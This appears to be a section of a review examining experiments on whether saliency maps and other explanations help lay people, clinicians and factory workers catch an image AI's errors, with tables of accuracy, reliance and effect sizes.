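The strictest test compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this comparison in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments statistically. It covered 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how people, an AI and the two together had performed. The papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions.

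An effect size expresses a difference in a common unit, so that researchers can combine results from different tasks. Here it is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{score of the pair} - \text{score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In an experiment where scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gap of about 2.3 points. But the pair did much better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.64.

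Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations. This result is weak evidence about saliency maps because their analysis covers every kind of explanation and mostly compares different experiments. It doesn't measure the effect of adding a map to a particular AI.

Their results are more useful when split by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect size of −0.54. The AI is often better than lay people on hard images.

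One experiment included a task at which people did better than the AI and another at which they did worse. In classifying bird images, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The bird result also shows that the difficulty of a bird task depends on whether people can tell apart the particular birds they see.

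People who compare faces seem to have the same trouble. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), a paper on judging whether two photographs show the same person, reports that people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it discusses.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar images. Its 320 lay participants did almost the same task as the volunteer. They saw a photograph, an AI's label and the AI's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half judged everyday objects and animals, and the other half judged dog breeds. The AI was ResNet-34, an older classifier that labels about 73% of everyday photographs correctly.

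Some participants saw no more than this. Others also saw one of four displays:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that most strongly supports the label;
- a map from a separate program that highlights the main object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- three similar training photographs from the class the AI had named.

Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photographs of it. After five practice questions with answers, participants judged 40 images without feedback. Ten of these were attention checks, and the researchers excluded people who did badly on them.

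An appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports results separately for right and wrong labels on ordinary photographs. From these, we can calculate sensitivity ($d'$), a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, separate from their general tendency to accept labels.

| Images and display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity |
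|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, no map | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 |
| Dogs, no map | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Dogs, Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Dogs, main-object map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |

People's sensitivity differed far more between everyday objects and dogs than it did with and without maps. Even without a map, people accepted more than half of the wrong labels for dogs. Grad-CAM made them slightly more willing to accept both right and wrong labels but barely changed their sensitivity. With Extremal Perturbation, they accepted about two thirds of the wrong labels. These sensitivities are rough because they come from group averages. The researchers also included many photographs on which the AI's confidence was misleading, which made the task harder than usual.

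Nguyen and colleagues conclude that saliency maps make people and AI together worse at identifying dog breeds than the AI alone. To check whether the maps caused this shortfall, we can weight the results by how often each type of photograph occurs in the original collections, as the researchers did. The table combines figures they published with figures calculated in the same way from their appendix.

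| Who decides whether the label is right | Everyday objects | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (accept every label) | 77.7% | 82.5% |
| AI alone, using its confidence | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| People without maps | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| People with Grad-CAM | 88.8% | 79.8% |
| People with three similar photographs | 88.2% | 82.9% |

"AI alone" here means software that accepts a label if the AI's confidence is at least 55% for everyday objects or 50% for dogs. The researchers calculated its score on nearly all the photographs, but the other rows leave out some ranges of confidence, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

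On dog images, Grad-CAM raised people's scores by about 3 points, because most of the AI's labels were right and the map made people accept more of them. But people with the map still scored lower than they would have by accepting every AI label. On everyday objects, people did better than the AI even without a map, because they could recognise many of its errors themselves.

The experiment also included adversarial images, which are photographs with pixels slightly altered to make the classifier fail. Every label for these images was wrong, so participants should have rejected them all. The published averages imply that people rejected about 68% of the adversarial dog labels without a map, 65% with Grad-CAM and 59% with Extremal Perturbation. For everyday objects, the rates were about 71% without a map, 70% with Grad-CAM and 75% with Extremal Perturbation.

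Across all dog images, ordinary and adversarial, average accuracy was 61.7% without a map and 60.6% with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was significantly lower with Extremal Perturbation (56.7%) and with the three similar photographs (57.2%). The similar photographs therefore ranked near the bottom on these images, where two thirds of the labels were wrong, but at the top in the table above, where most labels were right. They mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's labels for dogs.

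The appendix suggests why maps could make wrong labels for dogs more believable. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's whole face, which is a sensible place to look for any breed, just as the head is for both finches. The main-object program often highlighted the whole body or something irrelevant. People who saw its maps rejected more labels, both wrong and correct, but were no better at telling them apart.

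### Showing the answer, the map or both

In most of these experiments, people saw the map together with the AI's answer. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues also showed each one alone in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2023). Their 1,560 participants judged whether faces were real photographs or made by an image generator. In the main experiment, 1,260 people first judged 18 faces without help, then 18 more with the AI's answer, its heatmap or both. They had to mark the areas that led to each decision, and they were never told whether they were right.

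People got about 56% right without help. With only the AI's answer, they got 59% right, or 61% if the answer came from a version of the AI trained using areas people had marked as important. They stayed at about 56% with the map, whether or not they also saw the answer. The improvement with the answer alone was statistically significant ($p = 0.011$), while the changes with the map alone ($p = 0.315$) and with both ($p = 0.369$) were not.

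Adding the map seemed to cancel the benefit of the AI's answer. People who saw both agreed with the AI more often than people who saw only its answer, yet they were less accurate. Boyd and colleagues suspect that the map made people more confident in an AI that was often wrong. This is plausible, but the $p$-values compare each display only with no help, and a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't prove that the two displays differ.

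The AI was also too inaccurate for people to gain much from relying on it. One version was right about 50% of the time and the other about 60%. In each set of 18 faces, 12 were synthetic, so someone who answered "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%, better than the average in any of these groups. Unusually, the map was an animation that moved through the maps of ten models in ten seconds, which may have been harder to use than a single picture.

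In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the AI's answers with labels that were right 90% of the time and showed no maps. People's accuracy rose only to 63%, or to 65% when they knew how accurate the "AI" was. They would have scored 90% by following it every time. So lay people don't always rely too much on AI when judging hard images.

### Varying the difficulty within one task

The comparison between dogs and everyday objects doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the classes, the AI's errors and the participants also differed. Two studies led by Zelun Tony Zhang, a researcher in Munich, varied difficulty within a single task.

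In the larger study, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession. For 97 participants, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the suggestion. The other 103 saw no highlights.

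The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. Their difficulty scores ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people chose the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did. To keep the AI believable, the researchers mixed these with biographies it had classified correctly, so it was right about 74% of the time.

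People accepted more wrong advice as the biographies got harder. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted less wrong advice than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted slightly more. A rough calculation from the published odds ratios suggests that the two groups accepted equal amounts at a difficulty of about 0.5.

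The statistical support is modest. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong advice ($p = 0.039$) but not for accuracy ($p = 0.118$). The two measures can differ because a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer may choose another wrong profession. The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared how much each version of the AI had increased agreement with its wrong answers. None of the differences were significant. The conclusion that highlights stop helping on hard cases is better supported than the suggestion that they make things worse.

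If highlights don't help people with hard texts, there is little reason to expect them to help with hard images, since a highlighted region of an image is less informative than a highlighted word. However, this is an argument by analogy.

The smaller study, Zhang and colleagues' noisy-photograph experiment described earlier, is more direct evidence because it used images and real Grad-CAM maps. The 34 participants saw 240 photographs of familiar things, such as boats and birds, half with maps and half without. They had six seconds to give a first answer, then saw the AI's label, which was right 80% of the time, and answered again.

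The researchers recorded people's brain activity with EEG, which measures electrical signals through the scalp, instead of asking them how hard each decision was. They used two kinds of brain waves to sort each person's decisions into low and high mental workload. This sorting matched the images' expected difficulty (easy or hard) 79% of the time.

When workload was high, people's odds of resisting wrong advice were only about a tenth of their odds when it was low. People working with the AI outperformed either alone on easy decisions, but did worse than the AI alone on hard ones. They were no more likely to accept the AI's correct advice on hard images than on easy ones, so they weren't simply giving up and following it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as more willing to switch but erratic about when.

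The maps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. But with 34 people and few errors by the AI, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a considerable effect on over-reliance on hard images. The paper also gives identical figures for the effect of maps on resisting wrong advice and on accepting right advice, so one figure is probably a copying error.

The noisy photographs were hard because a familiar object was difficult to make out, which was a different problem from the finch. The researchers had expected maps to help in such cases and suggest that their study included too few such images.

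### Competing explanations

The maps may have done so little for people who needed help because those people had no independent view to compare the map with. This explanation fits the theory in earlier sections best, and it accounts for both the contrast between dogs and everyday objects and the highlights that helped only with easy biographies. Zhang and colleagues interpret the biography results this way.

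But an independent view doesn't seem to be enough. People looking at everyday objects often knew the answer, yet they accepted about 40% of the wrong labels with or without Grad-CAM. In the dog experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew each breed. Without a map, they were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% on those they didn't. Having heard of a breed apparently didn't help them distinguish it from similar ones, so what people say they know is a poor measure of whether they have an independent view.

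The maps may also fail to help because people don't think hard enough about them. The age experiment gives some evidence of this. People spent an average of 5.9 seconds on each face with a good map and 5.2 seconds with only the AI's guess, so if they studied the map at all, they did it quickly. But Boyd and colleagues made people spend at least ten seconds on each face and mark the evidence for their decision, and the maps still didn't help. Because that procedure only made people examine the face, they may still have paid little attention to the map. Settling the question would require an experiment that makes people use the map itself.

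The maps may also have been too poor to help. If so, better maps should lead to better decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. In the age experiment, good maps had no clear advantage over random ones. Nguyen and colleagues found only weak correlations, from −0.12 to 0.22, between how much of the object a map covered and how good people's decisions were. In Müller's review, too, map quality usually had little effect.

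These comparisons mostly test whether the map highlights a sensible place, not whether people would do better with an explanation that accurately reflects what the model used. Recent work on bird classifiers and other image models makes such a test more feasible. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examines models that explain a decision by giving credit to parts of the image. When a part was covered with a flat colour, existing models still gave it 75% to 95% of its original credit, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. The paper also introduces a classifier that calculates the evidence for each part from that part alone, which reduced the figure to 3%. If lay people did no better with explanations from a model like this, unfaithful explanations would be a less likely cause of the problem.

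Finally, the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Participants in the dog, face and biography experiments got no feedback while judging the test cases. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. They then used a different statistical method to repeat the comparison between people working with AI and the better of the person or the AI alone.

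| Conditions with AI explanations | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This matches the earlier example, where a viewer could learn what a diffuse map meant only from cases with known answers.

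The result is still tentative because it rests on 24 effect sizes from various tasks, the interval for the feedback conditions includes zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that people learn what the highlighted area means, as the line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues showed.

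## Experiments with clinicians and other image experts

If saliency maps do little for lay people because they can't judge the images themselves, the maps should help clinicians more, since clinicians can assess the highlighted areas. But clinicians may also notice the AI's mistakes without a map. Most of the experiments used older or deliberately weak classifiers, so they provide evidence about the people reading the images, not about the accuracy of current medical AI.

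### Experience and wrong advice

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, though less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The study gives an idea of the size of the problem that saliency maps are supposed to solve, though it didn't test the maps themselves.

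| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups scored within 3 points of each other. Experience made a large difference only when the AI was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. The two columns cover different mammograms, so if the 12 images were harder than the rest, that would explain part of the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence for this kind of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

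Readers who know enough to form an independent view don't always form one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also fixated less often and looked for less time in these cases. They may well have been able to recognise the cancers, but they searched less carefully after the AI had found nothing.

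False alarms are easier for experts to handle because experts can look at the marked spot. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks on harmless features of the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were tiny, but the result is consistent with the idea that experts can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it.

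### Adding a map to the AI's answer

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Sayres and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of a saliency map from that of the AI's answer. Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, either unaided, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* reports that the grades and heatmaps together made the ophthalmologists more accurate. Most of that gain came from the grades. Unaided, the ophthalmologists caught 79.4% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, compared with 87.5% with the grades alone and 88.7% with both grades and heatmaps.

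However, accuracy fell for patients without the disease, as *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* also notes. This is probably because a heatmap has to highlight something. It can draw attention to a small bleed on a diseased retina, but a reader may also take a patch of colour on a healthy retina as a sign of a bleed. If the AI had graded the healthy eye correctly, that reader was under-relying on it.

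Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested wrong advice more directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians short case histories with chest X-rays and asked what had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might report pneumonia because the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own, and the AI changed that as follows.

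| AI model | Change with predictions only | Change with predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did far worse with the biased model than with no AI, even when heatmaps showed that it was relying on the wrong parts of the image. If heatmaps worked as people hope, clinicians would have noticed this and ignored the model. The heatmaps appeared to recover about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

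Maps helped neurosurgeons even less in a study by Jin and colleagues of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The last increase, about 7 more correct answers in 875 readings, was not statistically significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The fixed order may also have reduced the map's effect, since surgeons who had just considered the AI's prediction had less reason to reconsider their answers.

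### Maps compared with written explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked separately at right and wrong advice, and at good and bad explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. In one block they saw only the AI's suggested finding, such as pneumonia. In the others they also saw a Grad-CAM map, a short written explanation, or both. The researchers picked Grad-CAM partly because it did best in the localisation benchmark described earlier. They chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

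Averaged over all the cases, the four displays made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The written explanation made people more inclined to agree with the AI, so these comparisons don't show that people with a map caught more errors than people with neither a map nor an explanation.

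The quality of the explanation mattered more than its format. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can rate well even if the AI's answer is wrong, for example when a map marks a patch that is abnormal but the AI misidentifies the abnormality. In one case from Kayser and colleagues, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, the explanations got high ratings, and participants who saw them agreed with the AI more. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, the explanations got low ratings, and participants who saw them caught the error more often than people who saw only the AI's suggestion.

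So a poor map is useful when the AI is wrong, because it exposes the error, and harmful when the AI is right, because it casts doubt on good advice. A good map does the opposite. Maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good map came with a wrong answer or a poor map with a right one. In the other cases, maps and text together raised accuracy over no explanation by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures in different places). The second set of figures implies a gain of a little under 2 points for maps alone. The effects are modest and come from an analysis with many comparisons, but they fit the bird experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which matching example photographs made experts more likely to accept wrong advice.

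Participants didn't notice which display helped them most. On average, they ranked the text-only version first and the map-only version last, just below no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two had the same accuracy by design. People spent longer on an X-ray with a map (39.6 seconds) than without an explanation (36.0 seconds).

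### Changing a first answer

Other experiments recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw a map, to see who changed their mind. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays. Each looked at up to three examinations of an arm or hand, chosen at random from 21, and said whether anything was wrong. They answered first unaided, again after seeing a Grad-CAM map, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

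| Participants and AI diagnosis | Correct unaided | Correct after the map | Correct after the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Both groups started out more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, which in principle put them in an ideal position to catch its errors. But both groups lost accuracy on the examinations the AI got wrong when they saw the map, and lost a little more when they saw the diagnosis. The students lost the most, almost 10 points in all.

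Participants saw the map before the AI's diagnosis, so they had to guess the AI's conclusion from the highlighted areas. This is an odd way to use a map, and it may explain why maps alone helped so little even when the AI was right. Accuracy dropped significantly after the map only in examinations that contained an injury or disease, where it fell from 65.9% to 57.6%. It then rose to 72.4% once participants saw the AI's diagnosis. If the map highlighted a different part of the bone, participants who had correctly spotted a fracture may have dismissed it.

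Students also said more often than qualified radiographers that the map had changed their mind (23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3%), and the gap was wider for the AI's diagnosis (32.7% and 19.3%). The numbers in the table are rough because each person saw so few examinations, and the two groups' accuracy never differed significantly. Many participants also did the study on a phone, where hairline fractures are hard to see.

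In one study, AI had little effect on the answers of highly trained readers. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 radiographers with extra training that qualifies them to write diagnostic reports. After seeing the AI's maps and diagnoses, the radiographers said they would change their answer in only 2 of 216 decisions and might change it in another 35.

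These readers did study the maps and often disagreed with them. When they had found something abnormal in an image, the map missed every area they had identified 45.8% of the time and matched all of them only 22.2% of the time. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of the 30 examinations, so misplaced maps were common even when these experts thought the AI had the right answer. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example with 60% and 23%, a misplaced map from this AI would have been a weak sign of an error. The readers still trusted the AI less when they disagreed with the map.

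Saliency maps changed specialists' confidence more than their answers in a study of rare genetic syndromes, some of which doctors can recognise from a patient's face. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 children from photographs. The geneticists first answered unaided. They then answered again after seeing the AI's probabilities for each syndrome, and 13 of them also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the AI's prediction. The AI was right on two thirds of the photographs.

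| | AI's probabilities only | Probabilities and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy on those photographs by about 20 percentage points, or a little more than one photograph in six, and the maps made almost no difference to this drop. The geneticists with maps became less confident when the AI was wrong (confidence was rated from −2 to +2). This could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order a genetic test. But Sümer and colleagues had few participants and their results varied widely, so the difference in confidence may not be real.

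One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5%. Its saliency map highlighted the eyebrows, which have a characteristic look in Kabuki syndrome. A geneticist who knew this could have used the highlight as a clue to the right diagnosis. An expert on the research team thought that many clinicians wouldn't know it, and the group with maps lost more accuracy on this child than the group without them. Even specialists may lack the specific knowledge they need to benefit from a map.

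### A benefit that appears only with correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human radiologist. In half the cases, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who read X-rays but don't specialise in them. Among radiologists, the gain was 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

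All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, and they counted a doctor as accurate if she agreed with it. A doctor who clicked "agree" without opening the X-ray would therefore have scored 100%. The experiment measures how much arrows reduce under-reliance, but it can't show whether they also increase over-reliance.

The researchers acknowledged this. In an earlier study, they had used the same cases with some incorrect advice, which doctors often failed to reject. The arrows were also hand annotations, not saliency maps. A senior radiologist had placed them on the features that justified the diagnosis, so they were about as good as annotations can be. A computed map would sometimes point to the wrong place, as the reporting radiographers found.

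### What experts see under a highlight

Experts don't always agree on what a highlighted area shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists CT images from lung cancer screening, with saliency maps made by covering parts of the scan. The radiologists marked and described 41 areas. They agreed on a basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of them (12%).

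That figure understates how much the radiologists agreed, because it counts only areas where dozens of people agreed completely or almost completely. On average, around two thirds of the radiologists chose the same label. They also saw only a single slice of each scan, whereas in normal practice they would scroll through neighbouring slices to tell a round nodule from a blood vessel seen end-on. Even so, a highlight will reassure a radiologist who takes the area for a nodule and alarm one who takes it for a vessel.

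Their descriptions also suggest why maps might fail to reveal the AI's errors. The AI had wrongly called three of the ten benign cases malignant. Most radiologists labelled the highlighted areas in those three as nodules, and they used words associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for the benign cases that the AI got right. The AI seems to have made its mistakes on areas that also looked suspicious to people. As with the two finches, a sensible highlight doesn't show that the answer is right. But three cases are very few, and the radiologists knew the AI's answer, which may have influenced their choice of words.

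Some specialists would prefer to see where the AI is unsure. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from an operation near the base of the brain, on which an AI had outlined arteries and other structures. The surgeons rated five additions to the outlines. A certainty map, which coloured each part of a structure by how sure the AI was about it, averaged 4.18 out of 5. A saliency map came last with 3.62, and surgeons did not rank it significantly above the outlines alone.

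The surgeons rated mock-ups of saliency maps, which no AI had computed, and made no decisions with them. One objected that the map didn't show whether the AI was "confident about its predictions". Others pointed out that it highlighted the most obvious anatomy, whereas the danger lies at the borders between structures. These complaints are sensible, but Kayser and colleagues found that the explanation clinicians liked best led them to accept the most wrong advice, so ratings can't show which map would help surgeons catch errors.

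### Who decides whether the AI was wrong

All measures of reliance depend on knowing when the advice was right. This is easy to know for a photograph of an ostrich, but the reference answer for a medical image is often the opinion of other readers, and a different group of readers may give a different one. If the reference answer is wrong, a doctor who rightly overrules the AI can count as under-relying on it.

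Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much this matters. Their readers were 51 high-school students, but the scoring problem would be the same for clinicians. The students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, once with an AI and once without. The AI was right on 70% of the images according to the collection's labels. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the X-rays without seeing those labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, a grade that doesn't clearly count as either healthy or arthritic.

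Rescoring the students' decisions by the panel's grades, without the doubtful images, cut measured over-reliance from 15.6% to 7.8%. The students hadn't done anything differently. Two changes in the scoring each account for about half of the fall:

| Labels | Images | Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 50 | 15.6% | 52% |
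| Original | 27 clear ones | 11.4% | 44% |
| Panel's | 27 clear ones | 7.8% | 35% |

Dropping the 23 doubtful images removed 4.2 points, because students had often followed the AI on those images when it was wrong according to the original label. Using the panel's labels for the remaining 27 removed another 3.6 points. The panel disagreed with the original label on only five of these images. On three, the panel agreed with the AI's report of arthritis, which turned 101 cases of over-reliance into appropriate reliance. On the other two, the panel disagreed with the AI's report of a healthy knee, which turned 51 cases of appropriate reliance into over-reliance.

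The last column, calculated from Baltay and colleagues' figures, is the more natural measure, because the number of errors people could accept also changed. It also falls, but less steeply. Neither 15.6% nor 7.8% is the true rate. If the doubtful images are kept, the researchers' counts imply over-reliance of about 14% when those images count as healthy and about 21% when they count as arthritic. The panel members often disagreed with each other too, so their grades are only a second opinion.

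The measured benefit of the AI also depended on which labels were used. By the original labels, the AI clearly improved accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 clear images with the panel's labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the doubtful images. The AI had been trained on labels from the same collection, so it moved students' answers towards the way borderline knees were labelled there.

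The students saw a Grad-CAM map and a confidence score with every AI answer. Since nobody saw the AI's answer without a map, the study can't show whether the maps increased or reduced over-reliance.

Other experiments are open to the same problem to different degrees. In the 2024 study, Rainey and colleagues used the participants' own majority opinion as the correct answer, so they couldn't tell whether those radiographers were right to keep their answers. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists judge the AI's findings. The photographs in the experiment with geneticists provided a firmer basis because they showed people with known syndromes, so the correct answer didn't depend on someone else's reading of the face.

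### For whom maps changed error detection

The best evidence that maps help clinicians catch errors comes from Kayser and colleagues' study of doctors and students, but it only covers errors that came with a poor map. These readers knew enough to recognise that something was wrong but weren't confident enough in their own reading of the image to ignore the AI. When an error came with a sensible-looking map, they did worse. Less experienced readers seem to be at greater risk, as the radiography students changed their minds most often and lost the most accuracy when the AI was wrong. Among more experienced readers, the reporting radiographers hardly changed their answers, and maps had no measurable effect on how well the geneticists detected errors.

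Experts can thus judge an image independently of the AI, but they often do so without the map. Müller suggested in a review that maps help people judge an image only when the AI is right, and the clinical results are mostly consistent with this, except for the errors with poor maps. Maps may help more in tasks where the main difficulty is finding something, such as the task in which Senoner and colleagues' radiologists improved with heatmaps.

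Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so their experiment can't show how often poor maps would accompany an AI's errors or its correct answers in practice. A hospital would have to measure both rates on its own patients, using a reference standard more reliable than one additional reader's opinion.

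## Tasks in which highlighting helps

The most favourable evidence for heatmaps comes from two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested factory workers who inspect circuit boards and radiologists who read chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

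### Circuit boards

In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged photographs of 200 circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component or one mounted the wrong way round. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but they didn't know how often it was wrong. They could also look at a reference photograph of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work.

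The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved every board would score 50% on this measure but 86% on ordinary accuracy.

| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
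| Right advice accepted | | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing workers down. Workers more often accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Their sensitivity ($d'$), which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from about 2.6 to 4.1, as calculated from the last two rows. It hardly changed in the dog-breed experiment.

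Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 beat the AI, and the group's average was slightly above the AI's. Every group saw the AI's score, so we can't be certain that workers with heatmaps also did better than workers with no AI help would have. They probably did, since workers who had the score but no heatmap reached only 88.6%.

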